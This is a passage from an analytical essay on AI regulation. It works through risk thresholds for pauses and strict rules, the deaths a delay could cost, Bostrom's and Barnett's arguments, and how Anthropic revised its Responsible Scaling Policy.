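Both people should support the disclosure law, and also the strict rule once it has safeguards. Safeguards can lower q by making the rule harder to capture, for example by letting someone other than the developer choose the auditor. They can lower h by limiting what officials may do, so that a captured or incompetent agency causes less damage. In this example, halving q and h lowers the dividing line from 17 to 3.5 percent, which does more to bring people into agreement than any likely change in their views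 about AI.

The alliance would still split if legislators offered only a choice between the strict rule without safeguards and the disclosure law. The person at 80 percent would choose the strict rule, and the person at 10 percent would choose disclosure. Orpheus16 concluded from such disagreements that people should ally with those who want the same policies rather than with everyone who worries about existential risk. Orpheus16 also pointed to several proposals between a full pause and almost no regulation, including reporting requirements, emergency preparedness and mandatory technical standards.

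People who disagree about P(doom) may partly be defining it differently. Amalthea, another commenter, said the relevant figure is the probability of catastrophe if somebody builds strong AGI, not the overall probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that anyone will build strong AGI, and a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if they do. The overall risk is then 10 percent, which is below the 17 percent line, but for a rule that takes effect only when AGI is near, the figure to use is 20 percent, which is above it.

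Many people's estimates also assume that governments will eventually step in. Someone who says 10 percent because they expect this may put p much higher, since p is the risk without the rule. Nobody can check these figures against past cases, so a difference between 10 and 20 percent is a weak basis for a firm position on a bill.

### The deaths during a one-year pause

The model leaves out the benefits that a delay would postpone. Barnett's threshold for a one-year pause is a cut in risk of more than 0.7 percentage points, based on the share of people who die each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year.

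The threshold also depends on P(doom). If AI kills everyone, it doesn't save the people who would have died during the pause. Let r₀ be the risk if developers go ahead now and r₁ the risk after a year's pause. For the average person alive today, the pause improves the chance of survival if

0.993 × (1 − r₁) > 1 − r₀

If the risk is now 10 percent, the pause has to reduce it by about 0.63 percentage points to be worthwhile, but if the risk is 80 percent, a reduction of 0.14 points is enough. Pessimists therefore need a smaller reduction to justify a pause, and most of them also expect a pause to reduce the risk by more.

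Like Barnett's own estimate, this calculation assumes that AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrives, although even a superb new drug needs clinical trials and factories. The benefit also depends on how long the people it saves go on to live. If AI gave them only ten more years on average, while a catastrophe cost the average person at least 40, Barnett's threshold would fall from 0.7 points to at most

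0.7 × 10/40 ≈ 0.18 points

Bostrom assumes much larger gains. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give people a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. Launching superintelligence immediately then gives people a longer expected life than never launching it if the risk of universal death, x, satisfies

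(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Kokotajlo and Bostrom both compare the choice to surgery. For Kokotajlo, the operation is regulation and the disease is AI development without it. For Bostrom, the operation is launching superintelligence and the disease is ageing and everything else that kills people now. The comparison can't settle the argument, because each side uses it to describe a different danger.

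The 97 percent figure is of little use for judging a one-year pause, because it compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets developers choose a launch date, waiting is often best, usually for less than ten years. In many of his scenarios, they should reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of that pause, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help them. Progress would slow once they had made the easiest improvements.

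That would explain why Kokotajlo expected a one-year pause to bring about half the benefit of a ten-year one. Barnett was sceptical of the explanations he had heard for how a pause would improve safety, and Bostrom's argument is one possible answer. But Bostrom assumes the rapid early progress without demonstrating it. If that progress never came, a pause would lead to just as many deaths and achieve much less.

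Kokotajlo said he expected a pause to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least ten percentage points, and that this would justify it even for the sake of an elderly relative with cancer. Whether it would depends on how ill the relative is. If the pause cut the risk from 80 to 70 percent, it would improve the relative's chances as long as their own risk of dying that year was below a third. If it cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent, the limit would be 11 percent. Many people with advanced cancer face a risk above both limits. Bostrom argues more generally that old and sick people have more reason to want AI soon, while young and healthy people lose less by waiting.

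All these thresholds are based only on people who are already alive. Suppose extinction would also prevent 80 billion future births, and each of those lives counts a tenth as much as a life today. The loss would then be twice as large, and Barnett's threshold would be half as high. Barnett defends giving priority to the living, arguing that morality can be partial. He doesn't want to sacrifice everyone he knows for a slightly better chance that the species survives.

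Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the forum discussion of the paper, he said he wouldn't endorse this view as a complete ethics but thought it could be part of a more plausible one. A critic in that discussion expected people to quote the paper's surgery comparison as a general argument for speed. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of speed and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

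*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier forum post, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, although it called any such estimate very speculative. It also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. If the people who run AI companies are like this, they may go ahead at a risk that is too high for everyone else. Better safety techniques might then encourage them to launch sooner.

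### What companies do without a law

Companies take some precautions even without regulation, so p is the risk that remains after those voluntary measures. Anthropic's safety policy provides the longest record of how well such measures last.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was slightly softer. It said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

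When Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy, it said the policy had done some good. The company had developed better filters to stop people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, and it had activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and California and New York later required developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic was assessing itself, and the other two companies might have written policies anyway, but the voluntary commitments did give legislators something to copy.

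The policy worked less well as a trigger for action. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would prompt other companies and governments to act, but it found it hard to tell when a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies end, more powerful models are available.

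In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

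An invented example shows how little one company can achieve alone. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster this year. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

If one developer halves its own risk, the total falls only to 8.7 percent. If all five do so, it falls to 4.9 percent.

Going first still helps a little in this example. Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe is true only if the careless companies would gain enough from the pause to outweigh its direct benefit. That is plausible, but Anthropic offered no evidence for it and said the situation had not yet arisen.

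Under the new policy, Anthropic makes a narrower promise. It will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong precautions, Anthropic will also delay if necessary to match them. Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when people who fear a race would most like a company to stop. Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

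Anthropic still slowed down voluntarily in 2026, when it held back Mythos and later postponed a training run. So a company can restrain itself, at some disadvantage to itself, even when no law or earlier pledge requires it to. But these delays lasted weeks or months, Anthropic could end them whenever it chose, and they didn't apply to its competitors. Voluntary policies also didn't prevent the security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer.

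This record suggests that a law would add the most where precautions are expensive and rivals are close, and the least where companies already do what it requires. Anthropic concludes in its own policy that it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the relevant frontier developers.

### Rules that legislators can reverse

A mistaken rule does less harm if legislators can get rid of it quickly. Suppose that in the first example a backfire adds one percentage point of risk for each year the rule stays in force. Over ten years it adds ten points, as before. If the rule expires after three years, the backfire adds only three points, and the dividing line falls from 17 to about 5 percent.

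An expiry date can also end a good rule. Suppose legislators mistakenly let half of the rules that work lapse, and the public gains nothing from those. The expected benefit then halves, and the dividing line rises again to about 10 percent. The person with p = 0.8 now gains six points from the rule instead of 11. People with a high P(doom) therefore have reason to resist the expiry dates that people with a low P(doom) insist on.

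Voluntary policies are the easiest to change. Anthropic lists three further versions of its policy in April and May 2026. This flexibility lets a company quickly fix a badly drawn threshold, but it also allowed Anthropic to drop its pledge. That is why supporters of a law want some of its requirements to be hard to change.

Repealing a rule doesn't always undo its effects. Bostrom points out that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI would make a dangerous leap when the pause ended. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed one. A short moratorium could also turn into a permanent ban. And lifting a pause wouldn't bring back the people who had died waiting for better medicine.

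Going without rules can have irreversible consequences too. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, or correct a mistake after human extinction. A disclosure law is almost fully reversible. If it proves useless, legislators can repeal it, and companies will have lost some time and money. It also produces information that helps legislators decide whether they need a stronger rule. It is therefore a good first step, even for people who doubt that governments will regulate well.

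Starting with reporting requirements is riskier if AI is improving faster than legislatures can act. By the time the reports showed that a stronger rule was needed, it might be too late to pass one. Legislators could instead pass the stronger rule in advance and have it take effect only if tests show that it is needed. In one of Bostrom's models, developers test a new system repeatedly, launch it early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. This works better than choosing a launch date in advance, but only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds suggests that the results may be ambiguous, so legislators would also have to specify whether a developer must wait when the tests are inconclusive.
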